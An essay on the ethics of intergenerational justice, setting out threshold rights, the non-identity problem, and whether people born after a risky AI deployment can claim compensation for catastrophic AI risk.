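# Threshold rights of future people and compensation for AI risk

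## The risk compensation argument and people not yet born

Threshold rights are rights to a minimum level of well-being or safety. Philosophers who think future people have them hold that anyone who comes to exist, whoever she turns out to be, can claim that minimum, and that a choice wrongs her if it brings her into existence below that level. The idea developed in debates about energy, natural resources and climate, where one generation benefits from a choice and a much later one suffers the harm.

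Advanced artificial intelligence could produce very large profits or wealth, an AI windfall. It could also cause human extinction, a collapse of civilisation or a lasting loss of human control. According to the Stanford economist Jones (2025), many experts put the chance of any of these, known as catastrophic AI risk, at 0.3 percent or more over the next decade. The windfall will go first to the systems' owners, while everybody bears the risk. Some writers conclude that everybody who bears the risk should have part of the gains, but it is much less clear whether this includes people who do not exist yet.

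### A share for everyone who bears the risk

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), three researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, make the argument for a share of the benefits in their book chapter *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They first drafted it in 2016 and finished the published version in 2018. The chapter assumes that this century may see superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive abilities across the board. Building it would carry some risk of destroying humanity, and that risk would reach everyone, including people who take no part in the project and never agreed to it. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Because she would share the risk, they argue, fairness requires that she also receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well.

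They generalise from the girl's case to what they call the Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people whom someone else's activities expose to risk. Under ordinary law, the culprit usually pays only after an accident. The principle is for cases where waiting won't work, because the victim would be dead or the culprit would have neither the money nor the insurance to pay. The extreme case would be a catastrophe that killed everyone. So the girl has to receive compensation for having been at risk, in the futures where the catastrophe never happened.

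Bostrom and colleagues stay neutral between moral and political outlooks and ask only how the prospect of superintelligence should shift each of them. Their conclusion about the girl therefore applies to an actor "to the extent that fairness norms form a part" of how that actor judges policies. They treat compensation as a desideratum, a feature that a good policy would have, and do not argue that she has a right to it. They add in a footnote that risky activities often benefit bystanders as well as endangering them, so a rule that charged innovators for the dangers without crediting them for the benefits could produce worse incentives than no rule at all.

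The caution matters for AI because the benefits to bystanders could be enormous. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) assumes that an average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, thanks to rejuvenation medicine. If *x* is the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, launching raises that person's life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. These numbers apply to the girl in Azerbaijan only if the medicine reaches her, and only then might it seem that there is nothing to compensate. If she bears the risk without getting the medicine, the launch lowers her life expectancy.

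The gains would not reach her by default either. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI development on its present course risks excluding billions of people from the benefits. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) later proposed spreading the profits by letting people all over the world buy shares in the leading AI companies. He grants that each person in a poorer country would have very little influence, though governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf. Such a scheme would distribute the gains according to wealth, whereas the Risk Compensation Principle ties them to exposure to risk.

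In the 2020 chapter, the people exposed include "at least" all humans alive when the dangerous transition occurs. Its closing list of desiderata refers to everybody alive at the transition "or who could be negatively affected by it". Neither phrase settles whether someone born fifty years after a transition that went badly counts as exposed. The second sounds wide enough to include her, but it does so only if a choice can negatively affect a person who would never have existed without it.

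### Parfit's Risky Policy

The British philosopher Derek Parfit did more than anyone to make that difficulty famous. His *Energy Policy and the Further Future* compares two cases. In one, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later leaked radiation kills and injures thousands of people. Parfit supposes that the same people would have lived whether or not the technician checked the tank. The technician has plainly made things worse for them, and the fact that none of them existed at the time is no excuse.

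In the other case, the Risky Policy, a whole community chooses between two energy policies that are both safe for two centuries. The community picks the one that gives a somewhat higher standard of living over that period but carries risks for the further future. Two centuries later, a similar catastrophe kills and injures thousands. Unlike the victims in the first case, these people would not have existed under the safe policy. An energy policy changes the details of everyone's life, including whom they marry and when they conceive children, and a child conceived at another time grows from a different pair of cells. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, makes the cautious claim that you would never have existed if your parents had not conceived you within a month of the time they did. The effect spreads "like ripples in a pool", and after a century or two it has reached everyone.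 Parfit asks how many people now living could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

Smaller interventions also change who comes into existence. The European Commission finds that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies, a figure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* entry cites to show how easily a policy does this.

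The non-identity problem is the difficulty that a choice which also determines who will exist cannot make those people worse off than they would otherwise have been. Unruh (2024), in *On Axel Gosseries's What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, traces how a few plausible assumptions lead there. With Parfit's stipulation about lives worth living written in, the reasoning runs:

1. The choice of energy policy determines which people exist in the further future.
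2. An act harms a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it.
3. The victims of the catastrophe have lives worth living and would otherwise have had no lives at all, so the Risky Policy has not left them worse off.
4. Nobody can wrong a person without harming her.
5. So the Risky Policy wrongs none of its victims.

Hardly anyone is happy with this conclusion, and the literature divides over which premise to reject. A minority dispute the claim about who exists. Wolf, in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, argues that this claim depends on too narrow a conception of personal identity, and that on a broader one the same child could have been born healthy or impaired. If that is right, the problem does not arise. Parfit would reply that the claim concerns only what would in fact have happened, and that every plausible view of identity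 can accept it.

Parfit accepted that the Risky Policy is worse for nobody but denied that this excuses it. He held that an outcome is worse if the people who live are worse off than the people who might have lived in their place, even when no particular person has lost anything. He thought the objection to the Risky Policy was just as strong as the objection to the lazy technician. He may well be right, but his objection is little help to someone seeking compensation, because it doesn't identify anyone the policy has wronged and who could therefore be paid.

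Threshold rights are an attempt to show that there is still a victim by revising the account of harm. On the revised account, a choice can harm a person by causing her to exist below a minimum, whatever the alternative would have been for her.

### Three groups of people

An AI policy changes who is born, just as railways did. A rule that delays a powerful system by several years, or a subsidy that speeds up its development, changes which jobs exist and where people move for them, and therefore who meets whom and when they have children.

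In an example with invented numbers, a government can license a powerful AI system now or wait ten years for better safety research. It grants the licence, and within a decade people permanently lose control of the system, which leaves everyone's life much poorer though still worth living. Whole lives are scored on a scale where anything above 0 is worth living and 100 is superb. Ana, who is thirty when the government decides, ends up with 35 instead of the 70 she would have had without the licence. Ben, whose mother is five months pregnant with him at the time, also ends up with 35 instead of 70. Chloe, born sixty years later, has 35 too, but without the licence she would never have existed. Someone else, perhaps Dan, would have existed instead and had 70.

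Ana stands for people alive now, and Ben for people who do not yet lead lives of their own but will whatever the government decides. Chloe is an identity-dependent person, meaning she would never have existed if the choice under discussion had gone the other way. The licence has left Ana and Ben each 35 points worse off. It has not made Chloe worse off, although her life is just as bad as theirs.

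People in Ben's position are probably few. Unruh imagines two risky policies, one of which endangers people within the current century, and treats that policy's victims as people who will exist regardless. That is right for anyone already alive. But if Parfit is right about conception, then within months a policy with wide effects starts to change who is born, and most people who are forty in 2100 will owe their existence to it. Unruh's point still holds. If comparative harm has moral weight of its own, there is an objection to endangering Ana that doesn't apply to Chloe, and someone could use that difference to justify caring less about future people.

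Whether a person is identity-dependent also depends on which choice is being considered, which complicates the example of the girl in Azerbaijan. If the choice is the final decision whether to switch on a dangerous system, she is already alive, so she belongs with Ana. But the choice could instead be between the whole course of AI development since 2020, with the transition coming in 2045 when she is eight, and a slower course. Her parents might never have met on the slower course, so she may be as identity-dependent as Chloe, even though she is alive at the transition and clearly in the group that Bostrom and colleagues meant to cover.

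### Rights, wrongs, harm and compensation

Everyday talk runs together four ideas that come apart here.

If you have a right, others owe it to you to act in a certain way. Philosophers disagree about what gives a person a right. On the will theory, you must be able to control the other party's duty, by demanding that they perform it or by waiving it, so you cannot have rights against people who died before you were born. On the interest theory, it is enough that the duty protects your interests. Threshold rights for distant generations need something like the interest theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intergenerational justice argues that it is enough that people will have rights once they exist and that acts performed now can damage the interests those rights protect, so future people need not have rights already.

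A person is wronged when someone fails to honour their claim. An act can be wrong without wronging anyone, and Parfit thinks the Risky Policy is such an act.

On the standard comparative account, an act harms you if it makes you worse off than you would have been without it. Two of Parfit's cases show that being harmed in this sense is only loosely connected to being wronged. In the first, a drunk driver runs you over and you lose a leg, but a year later war breaks out and the missing leg saves you from conscription and certain death. The accident has left you better off on balance, but the driver is still to blame, because only the injury was foreseeable. In the second, a surgeon scars an unconscious patient's face to save her sight. The surgeon injures her but does not wrong her, because the surgeon knows that the operation is not worse for her. Defenders of the Risky Policy might argue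 that their choice is like the surgeon's, since they also know that it is worse for nobody. But Parfit notes that the patient gets her sight in return for the scar, and it is doubtful whether existence is a benefit of that kind.

Compensation usually means making up a loss by moving a person towards the position she would have been in without the act that caused it. The 35 points are a natural measure of Ana's compensation, but Chloe's has no such measure, because she would not have existed without the act. Courts have faced the same problem in "wrongful life" suits, brought on behalf of a child with a serious inherited condition after doctors failed to warn the parents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Nonidentity Problem*, most courts have felt bound to reject the child's claim because the child would not have existed without the negligence.

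Chloe could still receive money without any of this. A society may owe her a fair share of its wealth simply because she is one of its members, whatever anyone did before she was born. The philosopher Axel Gosseries, whose book Unruh is discussing, thinks that duties to future people are mostly of this distributive kind. Bostrom and colleagues' separate argument from abundance would also support paying her. They calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5 percent of it would pay every human being $40,000 a year. A decent society would not refuse to share that much. Chloe might be content with either argument, but neither treats the payment as compensation for the risk that earlier people took, so neither would show that those people had wronged her.

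### A minimum for whoever comes to exist

Discussions of AI risk tend to overlook Chloe. The calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes only existing people, and Bostrom leaves for later work an impersonal view that includes every possible future generation. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the exclusive focus on existing people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Jones likewise measures the harm of a catastrophe by the value American policymakers put on existing lives, about $10 million each, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 per person.

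The weak person-affecting view lies between these two outlooks. It counts everyone who will actually exist at some time, but nobody who merely might have existed, so Chloe counts and Dan, who never lived, does not. On this view, a choice is open to objection because of what it does to one of the people who count, and it can do something objectionable to her without making her worse off than she would have been. The question is whether Chloe can appeal to a minimum standard owed to anyone who comes to exist, and whether catastrophic AI risk breaches that standard.

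The girl in Azerbaijan risks being killed, but nobody can kill Chloe before she is conceived. If extinction came first, Chloe would never exist and would have no claim against anyone. Any complaint she has must therefore be about the futures in which she does exist, and how the risk has affected her life in them.

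## Harm as falling below a threshold

Chloe owes her existence to the licence, so anyone who argues that it harmed her needs a non-comparative account of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intergenerational justice, in its 2026 revision, gives four definitions of harm. Whether a policy that shapes the far future can harm people living then depends largely on which definition is right.

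### Four definitions

All four definitions begin "an action harms someone only if", and all of them treat failures to act like actions. Paraphrased, they continue:

1. Diachronic (meaning "across time"): the agent causes the person to be worse off later than she was before the action.
2. Subjunctive-historical: the agent causes the person to be worse off later than she would have been at that time if the agent had not interacted with her at all.
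3. Threshold: the agent causes the person to come into existence below a threshold, or causes someone who already exists to be below it. She would not be in that harmed state if the agent had not interacted with her at all. And if the agent cannot avoid causing harm of this kind, the agent fails to keep it to a minimum.
4. Disjunctive: the conditions of either the subjunctive-historical or the threshold definition hold.

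The subjunctive-historical definition is a version of comparative harm whose baseline is the agent's complete absence. One odd result is that a doctor who gives a patient a poor treatment when a good one is available has not harmed her, as long as the poor treatment is better than having no doctor.

Neither the diachronic nor the subjunctive-historical definition can apply to Chloe, who had no level of well-being before the licence and would have none if the government had refused it. In the 2007 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the philosopher Lukas Meyer identified what each definition assumes when someone claims that parents harmed a child by conceiving it. The diachronic definition assumes that the child was already faring well or badly before conception. The subjunctive-historical definition assumes that a life can be compared in value with never existing. Meyer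 rejects that comparison, following David Heyd's argument that never existing has no value and that there is nobody for whom it could have any. The threshold definition requires neither assumption, because it compares a life below a certain level with a life at that level. It does require a general standard of how well off people are entitled to be, which has to be defended and whose level is disputed.

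### The threshold definition, clause by clause

Under Meyer's shorter 2007 formula, an agent harms someone only by causing her life to "fall below some specified threshold". This wording is awkward for people like Chloe, who start below the threshold and so never fall below it. The revised clause covers them explicitly.

The new wording also removes a difficulty about causation. McMahan (1997), in *Wrongful Life*, imagines a negligent physician who wrongly tells a couple that neither of them carries a genetic defect. They conceive a child with a serious cognitive disability. With proper screening, they would have had a different child without the disability. McMahan doubts that the physician caused the disability, any more than parents cause ugliness by conceiving a predictably ugly child, because the negligence only determined which child came to exist. This doubt doesn't affect the revised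 clause, which requires only causing the child to exist in that state.

The next element is the agent's involvement. If the government had never acted with respect to Chloe, she would not exist, and so would not be below the threshold. This may look like comparative harm again, but the comparison concerns only whether she would be below the threshold, so we don't have to say how well off she would have been instead.

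But for identity-dependent people, this clause excludes almost nobody. Suppose an earthquake in 2100 ruins the life of a woman who, like Chloe, exists only because of the licence. The licence did not cause the earthquake, but without it she would not be in that state, so the government passes the test for involvement. By the same reasoning, the builders of the railways would pass it for every badly off person alive today.

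The clause about minimising harm excuses the government. If it had refused the licence, the same earthquake would have struck other people just as hard. The government could not avoid harm of this kind and did not make the harm any greater, so the definition does not count it as having harmed her. But reaching that verdict requires comparing the people who exist with the people who would have existed in their place. Defenders of the threshold definition say that a person's claim does not depend on how well off other people would have been. That is true of whether the person falls below the threshold, but not of whether the government is excused.

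The excuse also seems out of place in a definition of harm. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, describes a lorry driver who takes every precaution and still runs over a child who jumps into the road. Had he missed the child, the driver behind would have hit it. The threshold definition does not count him as harming the child, because he could not avoid the harm and kept it as small as possible. The subjunctive-historical definition does not either, because the child would have been no better off without him. Yet the child has plainly suffered harm, and Unruh thinks the driver has harmed it, though he may not be to blame. She recommends separating the question of whether someone is in a harmed state from the question of whether somebody else has harmed her. This seems right, and it matters for future people. Suppose a poor generation must choose between a policy that leaves its successors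 15 points below the threshold and one that leaves them 40 points below, and it picks the first. It may well have done nothing wrong, but its successors are still 15 points below the threshold.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Read strictly, the encyclopedia's definitions give only a necessary condition for harm, because they use "only if". They can show that a policy did not harm Chloe, but not that it did. Two years after the 2007 version, Meyer and Roser's *Enough for the Future* treated falling below the threshold as a result of an action as a sufficient condition for harm, although a footnote on the same page gives the formula with "only if".

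If falling below the threshold is sufficient for harm, Chloe has a complaint, and there may be other kinds of harm. If it is necessary, nobody above the threshold can be harmed. In practice the encyclopedia entry treats the conditions as sufficient too, since it counts an act as harmful when either set of conditions in its disjunctive definition holds. The examples below do the same.

### Where the idea came from

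Seana Shiffrin approached the problem through wrongful life lawsuits in a 1999 article. A lecture handout on the article, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, 'Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm'*, uses the test case of Jimmy, a boy with a painful, debilitating and untreatable condition that he could not have been born without. People tend to think that someone deserves damages only for a harm, so Jimmy's claim depends on what harm is. Shiffrin's account is non-comparative, meaning that a condition can be a harm because of how bad it is in itself. According to the encyclopedia entry, she also holds that causing anyone to exist inflicts some harm that is more than trivial, because every life frustrates some of the person's interests. Many find this hard to accept. If she is right, the Risky Policy and ordinary parenthood both cause harm, and the size of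 the harm has to distinguish them.

In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) describes a version of the Risky Policy in which a lax rule on radioactive waste leads to deformed babies, children burned by acid rain and adults who die young of cancer. She holds that causing pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity harms a person, even one who would not otherwise have existed. Some critics reply that nothing can be bad for someone unless it is worse for her than something else. Harman grants this for the sake of argument, but says the comparison can be with life in a healthy bodily state with a normal human lifespan, rather than with what would have happened without the action. Her baseline therefore applies to particular conditions, not to a person's life as a whole. She offers these as clear cases of harm and does not claim that the list is complete.

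The encyclopedia somewhat misleadingly lists McMahan among the philosophers who developed the threshold conception, though his paper is mostly a critique. He borrows Joel Feinberg's notion of a "harmed condition", one that damages a person's whole network of interests, and points out that it needs a threshold of seriousness. Otherwise all parents harm their children, since everybody has inborn traits that get in the way of something. McMahan, for example, would like to achieve great things in philosophy but says he lacks the native intelligence. But with a threshold, the account misses cases just above it. Suppose the physician overlooks a defect that lowers a child's IQ by about 60 points, and the couple have a child with an IQ of 90 when they would otherwise have had a different child with an IQ of 150. An IQ of 90 is not a harmed condition, yet the negligence seems objectionable on much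 the same ground as before. McMahan concludes that the approach is at most a partial solution, though even that may be progress. His further objection, about whether the good things in the child's life make up for the harm, belongs with the question of whether people can waive such complaints.

Meyer connected the threshold with rights. In his account, a person below the threshold is worse off than she is entitled to be, and whoever put her there has failed in a duty to her. Meyer and Roser add a positive duty to ensure that people reach the threshold. They argue that it should be a sufficiency threshold, the level of well-being that counts as enough for the purposes of justice. *Threshold Conceptions of Harm and Non-Identity* (2023) describes Meyer's conception as one of the dominant ways around the non-identity problem and builds a sufficientarian proposal on it.

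### Ada and Ben

Another example uses invented numbers on a different scale from the one used for Ana and Chloe. The threshold is 100, and any life above 0 is worth living. A community chooses between a risky policy and a safe one. Under the risky policy, Ada will exist, with a lifetime level of 70. Under the safe policy, a different person, Ben, will exist instead, with a lifetime level of 120.

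The community chooses the risky policy. On the diachronic definition, it has not harmed Ada, because she had no earlier level to drop from. On the subjunctive-historical definition, it has not harmed her either, because she has no level in the history where the community chooses safety. On the threshold definition, it has harmed her, because she comes into existence at 70, she would not be in that state without the policy, and the community could have avoided harm by choosing the safe policy, which would have left nobody below 100. It has also harmed her on the disjunctive definition, because the threshold conditions hold. Her shortfall is 30, the distance from 70 to 100. The 50-point gap between her and Ben does not affect it, and Ada's complaint would be just as large if Ben's level had been 300.

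If both levels are higher, so that the risky policy yields Ada at 110 and the safe one yields Ben at 150, and the community again chooses the risky policy, there is no harm under any of the four definitions. This is McMahan's IQ case in another form, and Meyer and Roser accept the result. In their own example, a woman has a disease that would give any child she conceived now a slight handicap, but the child's life would still be well above the threshold. If she waits three months for treatment, she can conceive a healthy child, who would be a different child. Meyer and Roser hold that she does not owe it to her child to wait. She may still have an obligation to wait, but it would be based on the interests of other people.

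On another definition, a policy harms Ada if it leaves her worse off than the person who could have existed in her place, so Ada at 110 has suffered a harm of 40. Meyer and Roser reject this definition because the comparison makes no sense from Ada's point of view, since Ben's 150 was never available to her. They seem right, but rejecting the definition leaves a considerable problem. Parfit's judgement that the outcome with Ada is worse does not depend on where the threshold lies, and threshold harm cannot support that judgement when Ada is above the threshold.

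### The theft from the garage

For people who already exist, the threshold definition can look far too narrow. In the encyclopedia's example, a thief steals a new convertible from a wealthy man's garage. The owner is still far above any plausible threshold, so by this definition the thief has not harmed him.

Say that the theft takes the owner from 180 to 175. The four definitions then divide as follows.

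| Definition | Ada at 70 instead of Ben at 120 | Ada at 110 instead of Ben at 150 | Car owner, from 180 to 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diachronic | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| Subjunctive-historical | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| Threshold | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Disjunctive | Harm | No harm | Harm |

One response is to accept that a loss does not harm someone who stays above the threshold. Unruh quotes a later remark in which Shiffrin evidently thinks comparative accounts count too much as harm, since they imply that a billionaire is harmed by accidentally losing a thousand dollars. Theft might still wrong the owner by taking what is his, even if it does not harm him.

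Unruh thinks defining harm as falling below a threshold departs too far from how people use the word. In her example, a professor with a very high IQ takes a drug that lowers it by a few points, and it seems clear that the professor has been harmed and has not merely lost a benefit. Losses also tend to give people a claim to compensation, unlike failures to receive a benefit.

Accepting the verdict is also awkward because the non-identity argument assumes that nobody can wrong a person without harming her. Defenders who keep that premise and define harm only by the threshold must conclude that the thief does not even wrong the owner. If they give the premise up, they can say that the risky policy wrongs Ada without harming her, and they no longer need threshold harm to block the argument.

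The encyclopedia entry mentions one fix, which is to add a separate obligation not to push anyone to a lower level, wherever she starts. The disjunctive definition is a simpler reply. Under it, the theft is a harm because the owner is worse off than he would have been without the thief. This reply also helps with people who are already below the threshold. If the threshold is 100 and a policy takes someone from 90 to 40, she would have been below 100 anyway. On a strict reading of the clause on involvement, her loss is therefore not a harm under the threshold definition, but it is under the subjunctive-historical half of the disjunctive definition.

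Meyer and Roser had already adopted such a combination. Unruh defends a different one, in which someone suffers harm if she is badly off or if her well-being is lower than it was before. By "badly off" she means below a neutral level, where a life is going neither well nor badly. That level is presumably about 0 on the scale used here, so Ada at 70 would not be badly off overall, though any pain or illness in her life would still count as a harm. Combining two kinds of harm therefore does not give Ada the complaint that Meyer has in mind unless the threshold is also demanding.

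### Two medical programmes

Parfit's example of two medical programmes raises another problem for the disjunctive definition. There is money for only one programme. In the first, doctors test millions of pregnant women for a condition that, without a simple treatment, would give the child a handicap. In the second, doctors test millions of women who intend to conceive, for a condition that would give the child the same handicap. It has no treatment but always disappears within two months, so the doctors advise women who have it to wait before conceiving. Each programme would mean that 1,000 children a year are born without the handicap instead of with it.

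If the government cancels either pregnancy testing or preconception testing, 1,000 children a year will have a handicap. Those affected by cancelling pregnancy testing would otherwise have escaped the handicap, while those affected by cancelling preconception testing would otherwise not have existed. Parfit thinks that the two programmes are equally worthwhile and that it makes no moral difference which one the government cancels, a position called the No-Difference View. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes a practical version of this view, on which the reasons against each cancellation are equally strong, from a theoretical version, on which they are the same reasons.

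The threshold definition on its own applies to both versions. Suppose the handicap is severe, and children with it live at 70 while children without it live at 120. Whichever programme the government cancels, 1,000 children a year fall 30 points short of the threshold, regardless of who would otherwise have been born.

On the disjunctive definition, cancelling pregnancy testing harms the children both by leaving them below the threshold and by leaving them 50 points worse off than they would have been. Cancelling preconception testing harms the children only in the first way. If two grounds of complaint are stronger than one, pregnancy testing is the more important programme, and the practical version of the view fails. The theoretical version fails either way, because the children have different complaints. The entry suggests that a defender might deny that the second ground adds any weight,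 and leaves the matter to future research.

The conflict is sharper when the handicap is mild. If children with it live at a level of 110 and children without it at 150, cancelling preconception testing harms no child on any of the four definitions. Cancelling pregnancy testing makes 1,000 children a year 40 points worse off, which is a harm on the disjunctive definition. The threshold definition on its own agrees with Parfit in treating the two cancellations alike, but for the poor reason that it finds no harm in either.

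How much this counts against the disjunctive definition depends on how firmly one holds the No-Difference View. McMahan assumes it is correct, and many people who consider the two programmes share Parfit's judgement. But a child who has lost 50 points may have a stronger complaint than a child who could never have had them. Ana and Chloe differ in the same way, if 35 is below the threshold on their scale.

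### Justice above the threshold

Gosseries raises a different objection in *What Is Intergenerational Justice?* (2023), which Unruh reports in her commentary on the book. He calls the threshold account the "new grammar" strategy, because it answers the non-identity problem by changing what "harm" means. The new meaning suits sufficientarianism, the view that justice is chiefly about bringing everyone up to the sufficiency threshold, but it does not suit most other views of distributive justice. Gosseries's example is a view on which a policy is just if and only if the worst-off person under it is better off than the worst-off person under the alternative. Suppose a community must choose between two policies that would both put everyone above the threshold, but one would make everyone very well off and the other only moderately so. On this view, justice requires the first policy. Yet the second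 harms nobody in the threshold sense, so threshold harm cannot explain why it is unjust. Ada at 110 and Ben at 150 are a case of this kind. Gosseries prefers to separate duties of justice from duties not to harm.

Unruh replies that a threshold can define benefit as well as harm. A person above the threshold enjoys a benefit, a person below it suffers a harm, and distributive justice covers how both are distributed. An unequal distribution of benefits can then be unjust even if nobody has suffered harm. She grants that this weakens the connection between justice and harm, but it does not eliminate it.

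The reply works where the people compared all exist at some time. Suppose the risky policy gives the generation that chooses it a level of 160 and leaves Ada at 110. Measured from the threshold, the earlier people benefit by 60 and Ada by 10, and an egalitarian can call that unjust. The reply works less well for Gosseries's own example, which compares two possible worlds. There, Ada's benefit of 10 has to be compared with the 50 that Ben would have enjoyed, but Ben never exists. Unruh can say that one world contains larger benefits, but it is unclear who could complain about this, and the meaning of "harm" was changed in order to give someone a complaint.

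Her reply also adds a commitment. If being above the threshold is a benefit, then causing people to exist there benefits them, and there may be a reason to create them for their own sake. Some philosophers accept this. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, argues that causing someone to exist with a life well worth living gives that person a non-comparative benefit and that there is a moral reason to do it, though he admits that this conclusion raises many problems. Harman agrees that there is some reason to create every happy child, but thinks it much weaker than the reasons against harming. Meyer and Roser meant their account to avoid such conclusions, since they hold that people who never exist have no claims. A sufficientarian can reject Unruh's proposal and say that there is little injustice in Ada's being at 110. The threshold account would still apply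 to people like Ada at 70, but it would provide no objection on behalf of anyone above the threshold.

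## Whether people can be wronged by a choice they owe their existence to

If the threshold account of harm is right, the community that chose the risky policy harmed Ada by bringing her into existence at 70, 30 points below the threshold. It does not follow that the community wronged her. In *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, Boonin (2019) discusses Wilma, who could conceive a sighted child if she first took a pill once a day for two months. She instead conceives immediately and has Pebbles, who is blind. Boonin thinks we should accept that Wilma does nothing wrong. When Molly Gardner proposed a definition of harm on which Wilma does harm Pebbles, he replied that we could revise the premise that connects harm with wrongs, perhaps to the claim that nobody wrongs a person without making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. He thinks a revision of this kind would be as plausible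 as the original.

One can resist that premise by appealing to rights, because an act can violate someone's rights and still leave him better off. Magnusson (2018), in *Children's rights and the non-identity problem*, borrows an example from a 1986 article by James Woodward. An airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because he is black, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the airline still violated his right not to suffer racial discrimination.

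The crash was luck, though, whereas the community knew in advance that its choice would not be worse for Ada. In a closer example from Magnusson, factories pay poor people less than a fair wage for dangerous work, and the workers are better off than they would be without the jobs. The owners may know this and still wrong the workers. But the owners could have paid the same workers more, while the community's only alternative was a policy under which Ada would not exist. The question is whether that difference removes her complaint.

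### Three doubts about future rights

Some philosophers deny that future people can have rights against the living, partly because future people do not yet exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Richard De George argued in 1981 that future generations therefore cannot now be the bearers of anything, including rights. The usual reply is that future people need to have rights only once they exist. Magnusson uses Joel Feinberg's example of a criminal who hides a bomb in a kindergarten closet, timed to explode in six years. The bomb kills five-year-olds who did not exist when he planted it, and nobody would say that their rights are therefore irrelevant to what he did. *Human rights and climate risks for future generations* (Herrler 2022) quotes Derek Bell's observation that every duty based on human rights protects a right at a later time, since actions come before their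 effects. For example, a driver's duty to brake now protects a pedestrian's right a moment later.

The children in the kindergarten would presumably have existed whatever the criminal did, but Ada would not have existed under the safe policy. Magnusson answers that people like her are contingent future right-holders. If they come into existence, they will have rights, and a choice that creates them in bad conditions will have wronged them. Someone who rejects the risky policy for this reason is concerned for the actual person who would have lived a bad life, rather than trying to rescue a merely possible Ada from one.

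A right to reach a minimum if one exists doesn't include a right to exist. This answers the further objection that if Ada has rights against the community, she must have a right to exist, which the safe policy would violate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preventing someone's existence also harms nobody, because there is then no one whose interests have suffered. So the risky policy leaves an actual person with a grievance, while the safe policy would leave no possible person with one.

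The last doubt is that rights normally belong to particular people, and nobody can pick out Ada in advance. David Heyd, whose argument Magnusson discusses, thinks there is a deeper difficulty, because who the future people are depends on the choice that their rights are supposed to constrain. Magnusson replies that Smith had his right as a citizen, not because he was Smith, born on a certain date from a certain pair of cells. Jones and Brown have the same right. In the same way, future people will need food, water and somewhere safe to live, whoever they are. This reply works for threshold rights, which people have simply as human beings, though it would not work for rights that arise from a particular relationship, such as a right to have a promise kept.

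### Controlling a duty and benefiting from it

The will theory of rights is a more serious obstacle, because people in the distant future will have no control over our duties. Hillel Steiner and others conclude that such people can have no rights against us. Chloe, born sixty years after the government grants its licence, might still confront a few survivors who were young adults at the time, but most of the people who made the decision would be dead.

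On Joseph Raz's version of the interest theory, a person has a right when some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason for holding others to be under a duty. Ada's interest in reaching the threshold could be such a reason even if she can never call anyone to account. Infants also have rights on this theory, although they cannot demand or waive anything.

The choice between the will theory and the interest theory of rights matters for the best-known objection to threshold rights, which is that Ada would waive hers. The will theory makes the power to waive central to having a right, but it gives Ada no right against the dead. The interest theory can give her the right, but it does not guarantee that she can waive it. Anyone who presses the objection therefore has to explain why Ada can waive this right. This reply isn't decisive, because most ordinary rights can be waived.

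### The waiver objection

Parfit introduces the objection with a letter to *The Times*. A politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and a middle-aged man whose mother was 14 when he was born wrote in response. He granted that he and his mother had struggled while he was small, but he now had a good life and was outraged by the suggestion that he ought not to have been born. If someone told him that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, Parfit thinks he could answer that he waives the right. Parfit compares this with a man who has a right to privacy and asks a woman to marry him, and who does not have that right violated when she accepts.

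*Risking Future Generations* (Kumar 2018) quotes a similar passage from Parfit about a child whose mother knowingly conceived him with a condition that will shorten his life, though his life will still be well worth living. Speaking as the child, Parfit says he would not regret that she caused him to exist, would deny that what she did to him made her act wrong, and would waive any right that someone claimed she had breached.

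Applied to Ada, the argument is:

1. Ada has a right to a life at or above the threshold, and the community knowingly chose a policy that would bring people into existence below it.
2. Ada is glad to be alive and knows that she would not have existed under the safe policy.
3. So she would waive her right as far as this choice is concerned.
4. If someone waives a right, an act that would otherwise have violated it is permissible.
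5. The community could foresee that she would waive it.
6. So the community did not wrong Ada.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues in much the same way about the Risky Policy. In this version, the escaping radiation gives people an incurable disease that has no symptoms until it kills them at about 40. The community could not have asked for their consent, so Parfit asks whether they would later regret the policy. They would regret having to die young, but they would not regret having been born, so they would not regret the policy.

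He allows an exception when he discusses using up natural resources. He says that we cannot assume that everyone affected would waive their rights, so an appeal to rights "may provide some objection". This exception is large for a policy that shapes millions of lives. It is also odd, because two people with equally bad lives could differ in whether they were wronged just because one was cheerful enough to waive her rights.

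### Being glad and giving permission

The weakest step is from being glad to be alive to waiving the right. Harman gives the case of a man whom the Nazis imprisoned in a concentration camp. He suffered greatly, but the experience so deepened his character and his understanding of life that his life went better overall than it would have without it. He does not wish it had never happened, but the Nazis still wronged him. Harman argues that how awful the experience was is part of what made it wrong, not only his lack of consent or the Nazis' ignorance that they were doing him good. She holds that imprisoning him would have been impermissible even if his captors had foreseen the benefit and acted from a perverse wish to improve his life.

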